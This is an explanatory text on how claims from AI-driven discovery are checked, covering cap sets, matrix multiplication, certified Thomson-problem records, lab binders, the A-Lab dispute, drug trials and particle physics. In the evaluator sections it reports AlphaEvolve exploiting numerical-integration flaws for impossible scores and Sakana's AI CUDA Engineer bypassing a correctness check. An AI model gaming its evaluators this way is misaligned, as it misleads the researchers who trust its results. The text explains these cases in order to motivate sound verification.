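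Any two points determine the third point on their line. Where their digits agree, the third point has the same digit, and where they differ, it has the remaining one. For example:

- first point: 0 0 1 2 0 1 2 2
- second point: 1 0 2 2 0 0 1 2
- third point: 2 0 0 2 0 2 0 2

To check the set, a program confirms that it contains 512 different points and then goes through all 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. For each pair, the program works out the third point on the line through them and looks for it in the set. If that point is never in the set, no three points in the set lie on a line. The check involves working out about a million digits, which takes a fraction of a second. Finding the set was much harder. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are around 3^1600 possibilities, a number with more than 760 digits.

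A person wrote most of the program that found the set. The program goes through the 6,561 points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The language model rewrote only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every point 0.

The previous record was 496 points. The check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that 512 is the maximum. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only in dimensions up to six.

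Some claims depend on more than the object the program scored. FunSearch also raised the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow, from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2184 per dimension. The search produced a collection of 792 vectors, which a program can check directly against the rules. But the bound also depends on an earlier theorem for building cap sets in any number of dimensions from such a collection.

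A high score on many cases doesn't prove that a formula holds in every case. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, with coordinates from 0 to p − 1, one of its constructions has p^3/4 + 7p^2/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The evaluator could test only some primes, so the researchers had a second AI system, Deep Think, write proofs for the constructions. In one instance a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

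### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

The ordinary method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

Let A and B be the two matrices and C their product. The method forms 48 products, each a weighted sum of entries of A times a weighted sum of entries of B. Each entry of C is a weighted sum of the 48 products. One checks the method by multiplying out the brackets. Each entry of C then has one coefficient for each of the 16 × 16 = 256 pairings of an entry of A with an entry of B, so the 16 entries of C have 4,096 coefficients in all. In a correct method, 64 particular coefficients are 1 and the other 4,032 are 0.

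Each of the 4,096 coefficients is a sum of 48 terms, so the whole check involves fewer than 200,000 terms. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded the weights to whole numbers or halves, which a computer can add and multiply exactly. If all the coefficients are right, the method works for every pair of matrices. Testing it on random matrices would be weaker evidence.

#### How new the method was

The coefficients can't reveal whether somebody had already found a method as good. Google DeepMind (2025) announced an improvement on Strassen's algorithm, "previously known as the best in this setting". The last three words are an important restriction, because Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary or complex numbers. It uses this identity:

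a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each of the 16 entries of C needs two bracketed products, which makes 32. Products like a₁a₂ are the same across a row of C, and products like b₁b₂ are the same down a column, so they add only 16 more, for a total of 48.

Winograd's identity assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. People multiply large matrices by cutting them into blocks and treating each block as an entry, so they need a method that keeps the factors in order, as AlphaEvolve's does. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed but could not be applied to blocks. Their claim of the first improvement in 56 years is therefore about methods that work on blocks. Even among these, an earlier DeepMind system had found one that needed only 47 multiplications, for arithmetic in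 which 1 + 1 = 0.

Mathematicians soon improved on the result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) showed that complex numbers are unnecessary. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gave a version that has smaller rounding errors and works in any number system where one can divide by 2. All these versions pass the same test of 4,096 coefficients, so the test doesn't measure how accurate a method is on a computer that rounds.

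It also doesn't show that a method is fast. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, such as additions. If a program keeps splitting the matrices into blocks until only single numbers are left, this version takes about 38.7 million operations for matrices with 256 rows, compared with 33.5 million for the ordinary method. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it takes 1.87 billion, compared with 2.15 billion. The actual running time also depends on the computer.

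### Why a search finds the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose a cap-set evaluator removes repeated points before it checks for lines, but mistakenly uses the length of the original list as the score. A program that lists 512 valid points twice would score 1,024 instead of 512. Ordinary programs for this task never list a point twice, so the evaluator could pass millions of tests on their output without anybody noticing the mistake.

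A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will rank such a program first if its false score is higher than any valid score. The search then gives the program to the language model as an example to improve on, and the next version may list the points three times.

A false-pass rate measured on ordinary candidates is no guide to whether the search's top-scoring candidate is correct. An evaluator might pass only one in ten million ordinary wrong candidates. But once the search has found one that passes, most of its later candidates may be variations on it, and the evaluator can pass nearly all of those.

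Random errors cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose 1,000 equally good candidates each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score will be about 3.2 above the true quality on average, just because the search picked the luckiest candidate.

#### Two cases from 2025

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes low-level programs for graphics chips, and reported very large speed-ups. Outside users soon found that some of the programs weren't as fast as reported. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited flaws in the evaluation code, including one that let programs bypass the correctness check, and withdrew the speed-up claims.

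Fast code is harder to score than a cap set because a program can test the code only on some inputs, and because running times vary between runs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop for encryption software in which only top-ranked correct programs go back into the pool. "Correct" here can mean only that a program passed the evaluator's tests.

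In their first experiment, a problem in pure mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a function whose graph overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1. For a non-negative function with total area 1, the smallest overlap can't exceed 0.411, and the best known function reached about 0.37. Their evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a very irregular function that exploited this method and got an impossibly high score.

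If a function equals 1 very close to each sample point and 0 everywhere else, numerical integration gives an average of 1, although the true average is almost 0. The researchers recognised their false scores because such scores were impossible. A less extreme exploit with a score of 0.40 would have looked like a new record.

They say they would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. This closes the gap because the overlap of a step function with its shifted copy changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the width, so calculating it at those shifts and at the largest permitted one is enough to find the minimum. Elsewhere, the researchers saw exploits of evaluators that checked only at selected points whether a function was positive, and of evaluators that relied on a cheap language model's opinion.

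### Exact arithmetic, separate checkers and certificates

A search needs a fast evaluator that can rank imperfect candidates, but people can use a different check to decide what to accept. The *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, shows why this helps. For each pair of spheres that overlapped, AlphaEvolve's evaluator added the depth of the overlap to a penalty. This guided the search toward smaller overlaps, but computers round most decimals, so the penalty in practice often stopped at a tiny number instead of 0. Even an overlap of 10^-21 makes an arrangement invalid.

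Georgiev and colleagues therefore converted the approximate arrangement into an exact one with whole-number coordinates. If no two points are closer to each other than the farthest point is from the centre, any two are at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, which is the separation the spheres need. Because the coordinates are whole numbers, so are the squared distances, and a computer can compare them without rounding. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 spheres to 593, which gives 175,528 pairs to check.

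If people can't make the acceptance check exact and complete, they can have someone write a second checker independently and keep it out of the search. A candidate that exploits a flaw in the first checker will then usually fail the second, unless both have the same flaw. But if people adjust the search after each rejection and try again, they gradually optimise against the second checker too. A sound check, such as a correct version of the cap-set check, doesn't need to be kept out of the search.

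The third remedy is to release the object in a form that others can check with their own software. This also helps when nobody can repeat the search. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, most of them built on language models, and found that 83% released code but only 38% released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a run. A reader who has the list of 512 points can check it without seeds or run records.

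### Certified records for charges on a sphere

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations*, used all three remedies. The Thomson problem asks how to place N equal electric charges on a sphere so that their total energy is as low as possible. The energy is the sum of 1/distance over all pairs. The Cambridge Cluster Database lists the best arrangements known for many large values of N, and in November 2026 the researchers reported lower energies for three of them:

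| N | Energy in the database | New energy | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 912 | 400,657.6165027 | 400,657.6128841 | 0.0036186 |
| 1,382 | 926,576.1030330 | 926,576.0920600 | 0.0109730 |
| 2,502 | 3,060,842.2403807 | 3,060,842.1789774 | 0.0614033 |

The decreases are only about one part in 100 million. For N = 2,502, the energy is a sum of more than 3 million terms, and an ordinary computer calculation may round at every step. The decreases are much larger than the likely rounding error, but the researchers ruled out rounding as the cause by calculating with whole numbers only.

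They first moved each charge very slightly, to a point (a/d, b/d, c/d) where a, b, c and d are whole numbers and a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = d^2. Such a point lies exactly on the sphere. Two examples are (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3, −2/3). The squared distance between them is exactly 2, so this pair contributes 1/√2 to the energy. That number has endless decimals, but whole numbers can trap it:

70^2 = 4,900 < 100^2/2 = 5,000 < 5,041 = 71^2

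So 1/√2 lies between 0.70 and 0.71. The researchers used 2^80 instead of 100. The true energy can't exceed the sum of the upper limits, which for N = 2,502 is less than 3 × 10^-18 above the sum of the lower limits. For all three sizes, the sum of the upper limits is below the database value. The charges moved, but this doesn't matter because their new positions are also a valid arrangement.

The released whole numbers are the certificate. A reader can write her own program to confirm that every point is on the sphere and to add up the limits.

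#### Who wrote the checkers

Anthropic's Claude, working as a coding agent, wrote the search code and ran it on a laptop, while the researchers chose the problem and decided what to report. Claude also wrote the program that produces the certificate and two more programs that recalculated the energies. Those two share no code with the search, and their results agreed with the certificate to within 10^-9. The researchers list Claude's authorship of all these programs as a limitation, because programs written by one family of models may contain the same mistake. The certificate's arithmetic is short enough for a person to audit, which reduces this risk.

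Testing the search code on known answers caught errors in this project, but the separate programs caught none. Before any search, Claude's energy program had to reproduce the official scores of three published arrangements of 960 charges. It was off by 7.8 × 10^-9 because an aggressive compiler setting had removed the code that corrects rounding errors.

#### Two false records that exact arithmetic would have passed

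The search also reported lower energies for N = 3,552 and N = 5,872. The researchers became suspicious because the search had not accepted any new arrangements for these sizes. The charges in the database's versions had not quite settled into the lowest-energy arrangement nearby. Letting them settle lowered the energies by 0.0000150 and 0.0000123, just above the 0.00001 threshold at which the software reported a discovery.

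The energies were lower than the listed values, as an exact calculation would have confirmed, but the claim to have found a new arrangement was wrong. The researchers now let the database's arrangement settle in the same way before comparing, which removed both false records and left the other three unchanged.

#### What the failed searches show

The researchers report the sizes on which they found nothing, but some of those failures are weak evidence that no lower energy exists. To save time, Claude proposed letting only the charges near each change settle and freezing the rest. This version passed a test of whether it calculated energies correctly, but the test didn't check whether it could still find lower ones. It then ran for about 72 hours of processor time without finding any. The researchers then tried it on N = 2,502, where they knew lower energies existed. It found none in four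 hours of processor time, while every version that let all the charges settle succeeded within 15 minutes.

Shao and colleagues don't claim that their three arrangements are the best possible. For N = 912, one of five new runs found a lower value than the one two different search methods had reached, so agreement between methods doesn't establish that a value is the minimum. People have proved the minimum for only a handful of small N. The proofs for seven and eight charges have Lean versions from 2026.

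## Laboratory and clinical tests of AI proposals

Anyone can recompute the energies of the charge arrangements that Shao and colleagues released, at almost no cost, and get the same numbers each time. Testing molecules in a laboratory, by contrast, takes money, material and time for each candidate. Repeating a test gives a slightly different reading, so a weak effect can appear or vanish by chance. The test also usually measures a stand-in for the claim, such as whether a molecule sticks to a protein in solution when the claim is that it will treat a disease. The result covers only the conditions tested, such as the doses, the patients and the number of weeks.

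Scientists can't escape these limits by writing the claim in Lean. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) points out that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms, and that quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. It also describes how the astronomer Walter Adams announced in 1924 that he had confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity reddens the light leaving a star. Later experiments supported the prediction, but his measurements and theoretical assumptions were both flawed, so his result had given little reason to believe it.

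### Proteins that bind a target

Protein designs are among the cheaper AI proposals to test. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and AI systems now design new proteins, called *binders*, to do this. A laboratory uses cells to make each designed protein, then measures whether it attaches to the target.

Surface plasmon resonance is a common way to measure how tightly two proteins bind. The laboratory fixes one protein to a thin gold film and lets a solution of the other flow over it. Molecules that attach change how light reflects from the film, so the signal rises. When plain liquid follows, the signal falls as the molecules come off. The laboratory uses the two rates to calculate the dissociation constant, K_D. This is the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a smaller K_D means tighter binding. At concentration c, the occupied share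 is c / (c + K_D).

*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a test of this kind on GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. An AI agent described protein structures in words, and a second model turned the descriptions into designs. The researchers limited the search to 1,000 designs and chose 90 for laboratory testing. An outside company, Adaptyv Bio, tested 89 of them and classified nine as binders. The best had a K_D of 107 nanomolar, so at a concentration of 1,000 nanomolar it would occupy about 90% of the binding sites.

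Nine binders out of 89 is a hit rate of 10.1%, but the researchers report 6.7% because they count only the six with a K_D below 1,000 nanomolar. Another group had previously tested 30 designs for GM2A and found no binders. That failure is weak evidence that the earlier method was worse, since a method with a true hit rate of 6.7% would find nothing in 30 tries about 12% of the time.

Other targets have given much higher rates. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports 29 hits, or 82.9%, among small proteins designed to bind PD-L1, a protein that many tumours carry on their surface. For a second target, IFNAR2, four of nine designs bound. These nine were the only designs the laboratory could produce in acceptable form, so the rate among all attempted designs may be lower. Four out of nine is also compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 79%.

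Success with one type of molecule doesn't always carry over to another. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* tested peptides (short protein fragments) made with a popular design program. Peptides for two cancer-related proteins bound well, but those for the contact between a third, PD-L1, and its partner PD-1 showed no detectable binding.

#### Sticking to the wrong thing

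A signal can also come from the apparatus. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold and bind to a target. The agents received the laboratory results after each round and designed the next batch. The two targets were myoglobin, a muscle protein, and thrombin, which helps blood clot.

| Round | Hits on myoglobin | Hits on thrombin |
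|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 0 of 167 |
| 2 | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 54 of 208 (26.0%) |
| 3 | 184 of 549 (33.5%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |

The myoglobin rate fell in the second round because the researchers had added a counter-screen, which removes strands that look like hits but stick to the supporting material instead of the target. The result for thrombin was zero because the working part of each strand had stuck to the standard end pieces that laboratories use for copying DNA, so the test gave little evidence about whether the designs themselves could bind.

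An agent that learns from an assay without a counter-screen would probably produce more and more strands that stick to the apparatus, much as AlphaEvolve exploited errors in its evaluators. A laboratory can add controls for the false signals it has thought of.

#### What binding shows

A good binding assay shows that a protein attaches to the purified target in the test solution, with roughly the measured strength. The structures pictured for the GM2A binders are computer predictions, and a binding curve cannot confirm a protein's shape or where it attaches.

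A useful drug has to do more than bind its target, and each further property needs its own test. PD-L1 switches off immune cells by attaching to PD-1, so a cancer drug aimed at PD-L1 must block that contact, and a protein that attaches elsewhere on PD-L1 may not block it. The drug also has to avoid other proteins, survive in the blood and reach the tumour. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* describes how proteins designed for the coronavirus can stick to copies of themselves more as their binding to the target improves.

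### Crystals and the A-Lab dispute

In 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions from a system called GNoME for up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. The main catalogue of known inorganic crystals had about 200,000 entries. "Stable" here means that, according to a calculation, the atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone can make the crystal, or how.

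In the same year, a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, described the A-Lab, a laboratory that could test predictions without people. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the product with X-rays. An algorithm analysed the measurement to determine whether the synthesis had worked and, if not, changed the recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose targets that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, predicted to be stable or very nearly so. Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and that the group claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts, a success rate of 71%.

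#### Reading an X-ray pattern

A crystal contains regularly spaced layers of atoms. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart when they arrive at an angle θ that satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ

A powder contains crystals facing every way, so the detector records a peak for each spacing in the crystal, and the set of peaks helps identify the material. In *Rietveld refinement*, software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would give, then adjusts details such as the spacing until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

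One of the A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, shows what can go wrong. It is an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The Materials Project predicted an *ordered* version, where each metal has its own fixed positions. Chemists had long known of *disordered* mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, where the two metals share the same positions at random.

In the ordered version, every second layer contains no nickel. Reflections from unlike layers don't fully cancel, which gives an extra peak for the spacing of 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the usual laboratory wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, sin θ is 0.183 and θ is about 10.6 degrees. Instruments report twice this angle, so the peak should appear near 21.1 degrees. In the disordered version, all layers have the same average composition, so the reflections cancel.

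The A-Lab's pattern had no such peak. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) also estimated the composition from the spacing, which is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and about 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's value is about a quarter of the way from the first to the second. So the robots had made a mixture with the intended proportions, but it belonged to a series that chemists had studied for years.

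#### The critique

Leeman and colleagues went through the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab had classed as full successes and found at least one fault in the analysis of 35:

- In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the measurement so badly that it was no evidence for the structure.
- In 8 cases the A-Lab had fitted a different structure from the one it had set out to make, as with Mg₃NiO₄.
- In 24 cases there was no evidence for the ordering that would distinguish the product from a known disordered compound.
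- In 3 cases the compound was already in the catalogue of known crystals.

According to one analysis, none of the A-Lab's materials was new when the lab's paper appeared. Some were variants of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

A missing peak in an X-ray pattern can refute an ordered structure, but sometimes the ordered and disordered versions of a compound give almost identical patterns. This happens with one compound containing tin and antimony, because how strongly an atom scatters X-rays depends on its number of electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51. Even an excellent fit to the ordered version would not support it over the disordered one, so researchers would need another method to distinguish them.

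Leeman and colleagues blame a testing strategy that looks only for confirmation. The algorithm checked whether the target could explain the pattern, but it should also have checked whether known compounds could. For the supposed compound of barium, zirconium, tin and oxygen, they fit the pattern much better with a mixture of two known compounds and two unreacted starting materials.

The test for novelty had a similar gap. The A-Lab treated a compound as new if it was in the Materials Project but absent from the catalogue of known crystals. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so an ordered rearrangement of a familiar material could count as a discovery. Leeman and colleagues saw the same problem in the small part of GNoME's predictions they examined. They don't claim the ordered compounds are impossible to make, and expect different recipes might produce some of them.

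#### The correction

The A-Lab group published a correction in *Nature* more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and they changed the article to say so. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and, by their count, the platform had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive from X-rays alone. Reviewers examined this analysis. Szymanski and colleagues dropped one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. It was one of those that Leeman and colleagues had called a known material, first reported in 1970.

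The claim to have discovered dozens of materials new to science no longer stands, but the claim that robots made most of their targets still stands in a reduced form. The two sides still disagree about how much the X-ray data establish. Reanalyzing the existing patterns carefully can correct a bad fit, but it can't reveal atomic ordering that hardly affects them. Resolving the disagreement over compounds that may have such ordering requires a new measurement, such as neutron diffraction, in which scattering strength doesn't depend on the number of electrons.

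The A-Lab's experiments were real, and its furnaces and X-ray machines may have worked perfectly. The mistakes arose in interpreting the measurements, where an algorithm had replaced a chemist who would have recognised a familiar mixture.

### Rentosertib and drug trials

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gets steadily worse. About five million people worldwide have it, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account from PUMCH, the hospital that led a trial of the drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a protein to block, TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from choosing the protein to nominating the molecule. Animal studies and a first trial in 78 healthy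 people followed.

The next trial, phase 2a, tested the drug in patients. According to Insilico Medicine, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to four groups. For 12 weeks, one group took a placebo, and the others took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

The trial's main measure was how many patients had an adverse event, meaning any medical problem during treatment, whatever the cause. The rates were similar in all four groups, so the trial met its main goal. Most events were mild or moderate. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rarer side effects.

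The result that attracted attention was a secondary one, the change in forced vital capacity. This is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, and it falls as the disease advances. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

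This result is encouraging but uncertain. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients. The two averages differ by 118.7 ml, and a rough calculation from their intervals gives a range for the difference from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three groups on the drug, and the best of several results tends to look better than it is. Patients want to breathe more easily and live longer, and lung capacity is a stand-in for those outcomes. The investigators called for longer and larger trials.

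#### Harm that a short trial cannot see

Calling a drug safe in the long term means claiming that certain harms are absent, just as calling a route the shortest means claiming that no shorter one exists. One clear case of harm can refute the safety claim, but observing healthy patients can't prove it, however many there are.

About 54 people took rentosertib in this trial. If a serious side effect affects one patient in 100 within 12 weeks, the chance that none of the 54 would have it is 0.99^54, or about 58%. By a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of patients, seeing no cases in a group this size rules out only rates above about 5.6%. A larger trial could rule out lower rates, but no 12-week trial can detect a harm that takes a year to develop, and patients with this disease may need treatment for the rest of their lives.

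Further trials would reduce these gaps. A US trial is meant to test the same drug again in 60 patients for up to 12 weeks. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports that Insilico also plans a phase 3 trial, the large comparison that normally comes before approval. Regulators continue to collect reports of harm after they approve a drug, because even phase 3 trials miss rare effects.

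#### How AI-found drugs fare by phase

The evidence across many drugs is still thin. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's historical average. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, close to the average, though the sample was small. There were almost no phase 3 results. According to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine's post about the 2025 trial, no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing.

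Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a molecule and how their bodies absorb and remove it. Design programs can optimize for these properties because chemists have data on thousands of earlier molecules. Phase 2 begins to test whether blocking the chosen protein helps patients, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. The early figures are consistent with AI having improved the molecules more than the choice of target proteins, but a few unexpected results could change this pattern.

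*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* treats rentosertib's progress as evidence that AI can help identify a target and improve a molecule aimed at it, when the target is well characterised. A single promising phase 2a trial is weak support for a method unless we also know how many other AI-found molecules failed in trials.

Drug development also reverses the usual asymmetry, because candidate molecules have become quicker to find than to check. Insilico says that it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to having a candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. The clinical trials that follow take years, and faster computers can't shorten the time needed to observe whether a patient's lungs deteriorate.

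### When the AI is part of the instrument

In the cases so far, the AI's proposal is separate from the experiment, though less clearly at the A-Lab, where an algorithm read the results. In particle physics, physicists may use AI in nearly every step of the measurement.

The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second. Software decides within microseconds which ones to keep and permanently discards the rest. Other software works out from the detector signals which particles were present. Physicists then simulate what the detector would record if no new particle existed, and a difference from the real data too large to be chance counts as a discovery. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes uses of machine learning at each of these stages.

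Physicists want to use neural networks to simulate collisions because full simulations are slow. Each one takes 1 to 10 seconds, and an analysis may need one to ten billion of them, which would take a single processor about 30 to 3,000 years. A network trained to imitate the full simulation can be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But the network then helps define what counts as a surprise, so the check is no longer independent of the network.

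#### Less sensitive or biased

Grosso and colleagues distinguish errors that waste data from errors that produce false results. Suppose a program that picks out a certain kind of particle finds 60% of them when a better one would find 80%. Physicists will need more data, but their conclusion will still be valid if they know the figure is 60% and account for it. If the figure changes with conditions in the detector and they haven't allowed for this, their conclusion may be wrong.

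The second kind can be serious. Suppose a network predicts 10,000 ordinary collisions where the true average is 10,500. Random variation in such a count is about the square root of 10,000, or 100. The experiment will record about 500 more collisions than predicted, which is five times the random variation and the usual threshold for announcing a discovery in particle physics. Collecting 100 times as much data makes the bias look even more like a discovery, because the excess grows to 50,000 while the random variation grows only to 1,000.

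Physicists can compare the network's output with real data from a region where they expect nothing new, correct the output, and carry the remaining uncertainty into the final result. The network must not have been trained on these data. If an AI agent runs the analysis, it should tune its methods only on simulated collisions and leave the real data for a single test at the end. If a program has searched the data for anything unusual, physicists should test what it found on separate data or correct for the number of places it searched. Otherwise its best find will look too impressive, because a search of many places is likely to turn up something unusual by chance.

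They don't ask physicists to understand every network. The individual decisions of a particle-finding program can stay opaque once it has passed thorough tests on real data, and so can the inner workings of a fast simulation whose overall statistics are right. This is close to the reliabilist view that Durán and Formanek defend for computer simulations. But physicists do need to know what is unusual about the collisions in an unexplained excess, because a detector fault can also produce a large one.

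#### Limits of checking the instrument

Grosso and colleagues contrast physics analyses with mathematics, where the proof checker Lean lets an AI system explore aggressively because it rejects invalid proofs. They write that "no analogous verification infrastructure exists for physics analyses." The correctness of an analysis is a matter of probability and expert judgement, and sometimes becomes clear only later.

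The available tests also rest on assumptions. In a simulation, physicists know the right answer because they put it there, but the simulation may not match the real detector. A program can learn to exploit the difference, pass every simulated test, and then fail on real data. Real data from a quiet region avoid this problem only if the region is as quiet as physicists think and resembles the region they are searching. A discovery would involve a phenomenon nobody has seen, so nobody can test a method on it in advance.

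The article belongs to *VERaiPHY*, a series meant to set common standards. In the series' opening article, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) say that physicists have dealt less systematically with validation than with the gains in speed and precision. For now, a physicist who reads about an AI-assisted discovery has to look at the particular tests behind it.

### When a costly test is still a bargain

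Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, argues that AI can produce hypotheses faster than anyone can test them, because the capacity of laboratories and clinical trials doesn't grow as quickly. People who build AI design tools reply that AI should be compared with older search methods, which needed many more tests. *Latent-X* (2025), a paper from a company that sells such a tool, says that traditional screening tests millions of random compounds, with success rates below 1%.

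This reply is right for binders. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that older computational methods succeeded less than 1% or even 0.01% of the time, depending on the target. A laboratory has to test an average of 10,000 designs to find each binder at a 0.01% success rate, compared with 15 at the 6.7% rate for GM2A. Baker Lab's *Deep learning improves protein binder design tenfold* (2023) reported a nearly tenfold gain from adding deep learning to a physics-based method. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates of 10–100%, and *PXDesign* reports 17–82% on six of seven targets.

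Much of the saving comes from screening designs with a cheap computed score before testing them in the laboratory. Suppose one design in 100 binds, a laboratory test costs 100 and a computed score costs 1. Testing 10,000 designs in the laboratory costs 1,000,000 and finds 100 binders, at 10,000 each. If researchers score all the designs first, and the score passes half of the binders and 5% of the rest, the laboratory tests 50 binders and 495 non-binders. The total cost falls to 64,500, or 1,290 per binder, but half of the binders are lost.

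If the score passes half of all designs, the laboratory has to test 5,000 designs to find the same 50 binders. Each binder then costs 10,200, which is more than without screening. So staged screening saves money only if the cheap score separates good designs from bad ones of the kind the search produces.

How well computed scores predict laboratory results varies. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* compared more than 200 computed features with laboratory results for 3,766 designs on 15 targets, because researchers had been choosing which designs to test by rules of thumb. A-Alpha Bio's *Overconfident* found that one popular confidence score passed many non-binders in a collection of antibody fragments. A-Alpha Bio sells laboratory measurements, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but other groups can check it against their own data.

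The reply also assumes that the last test measures something close to what is claimed and that a mistake has minor consequences. If a laboratory wrongly accepts a binder, one more assay will probably expose the error. The A-Lab's automatic reading of X-ray patterns saved time at first, but two groups of chemists later had to go through the results by hand.

Computed scores, cell cultures and animal tests can rule out bad molecules before anyone takes them, which saves money and protects volunteers. They can't replace clinical trials, because they can't show what a drug does to patients over five years. Cheaper discovery will lower the cost of a successful drug only if a larger share of the molecules that enter trials work. If AI triples the number of candidates and about 60% of them still fail in phase 2, the number of phase 2 trials triples as well.

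## Checking by expert readers

A mathematical proof can be checked without clinical trials or laboratory experiments, but someone who knows the field has to read it unless it has a Lean version. For a specialised result, only a few people may be able to do this, and AI systems can now write proofs faster than those people can read them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and sorted into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every manuscript came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claimed results include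 a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems.

About 42% of the main results had Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean versions could contain errors.

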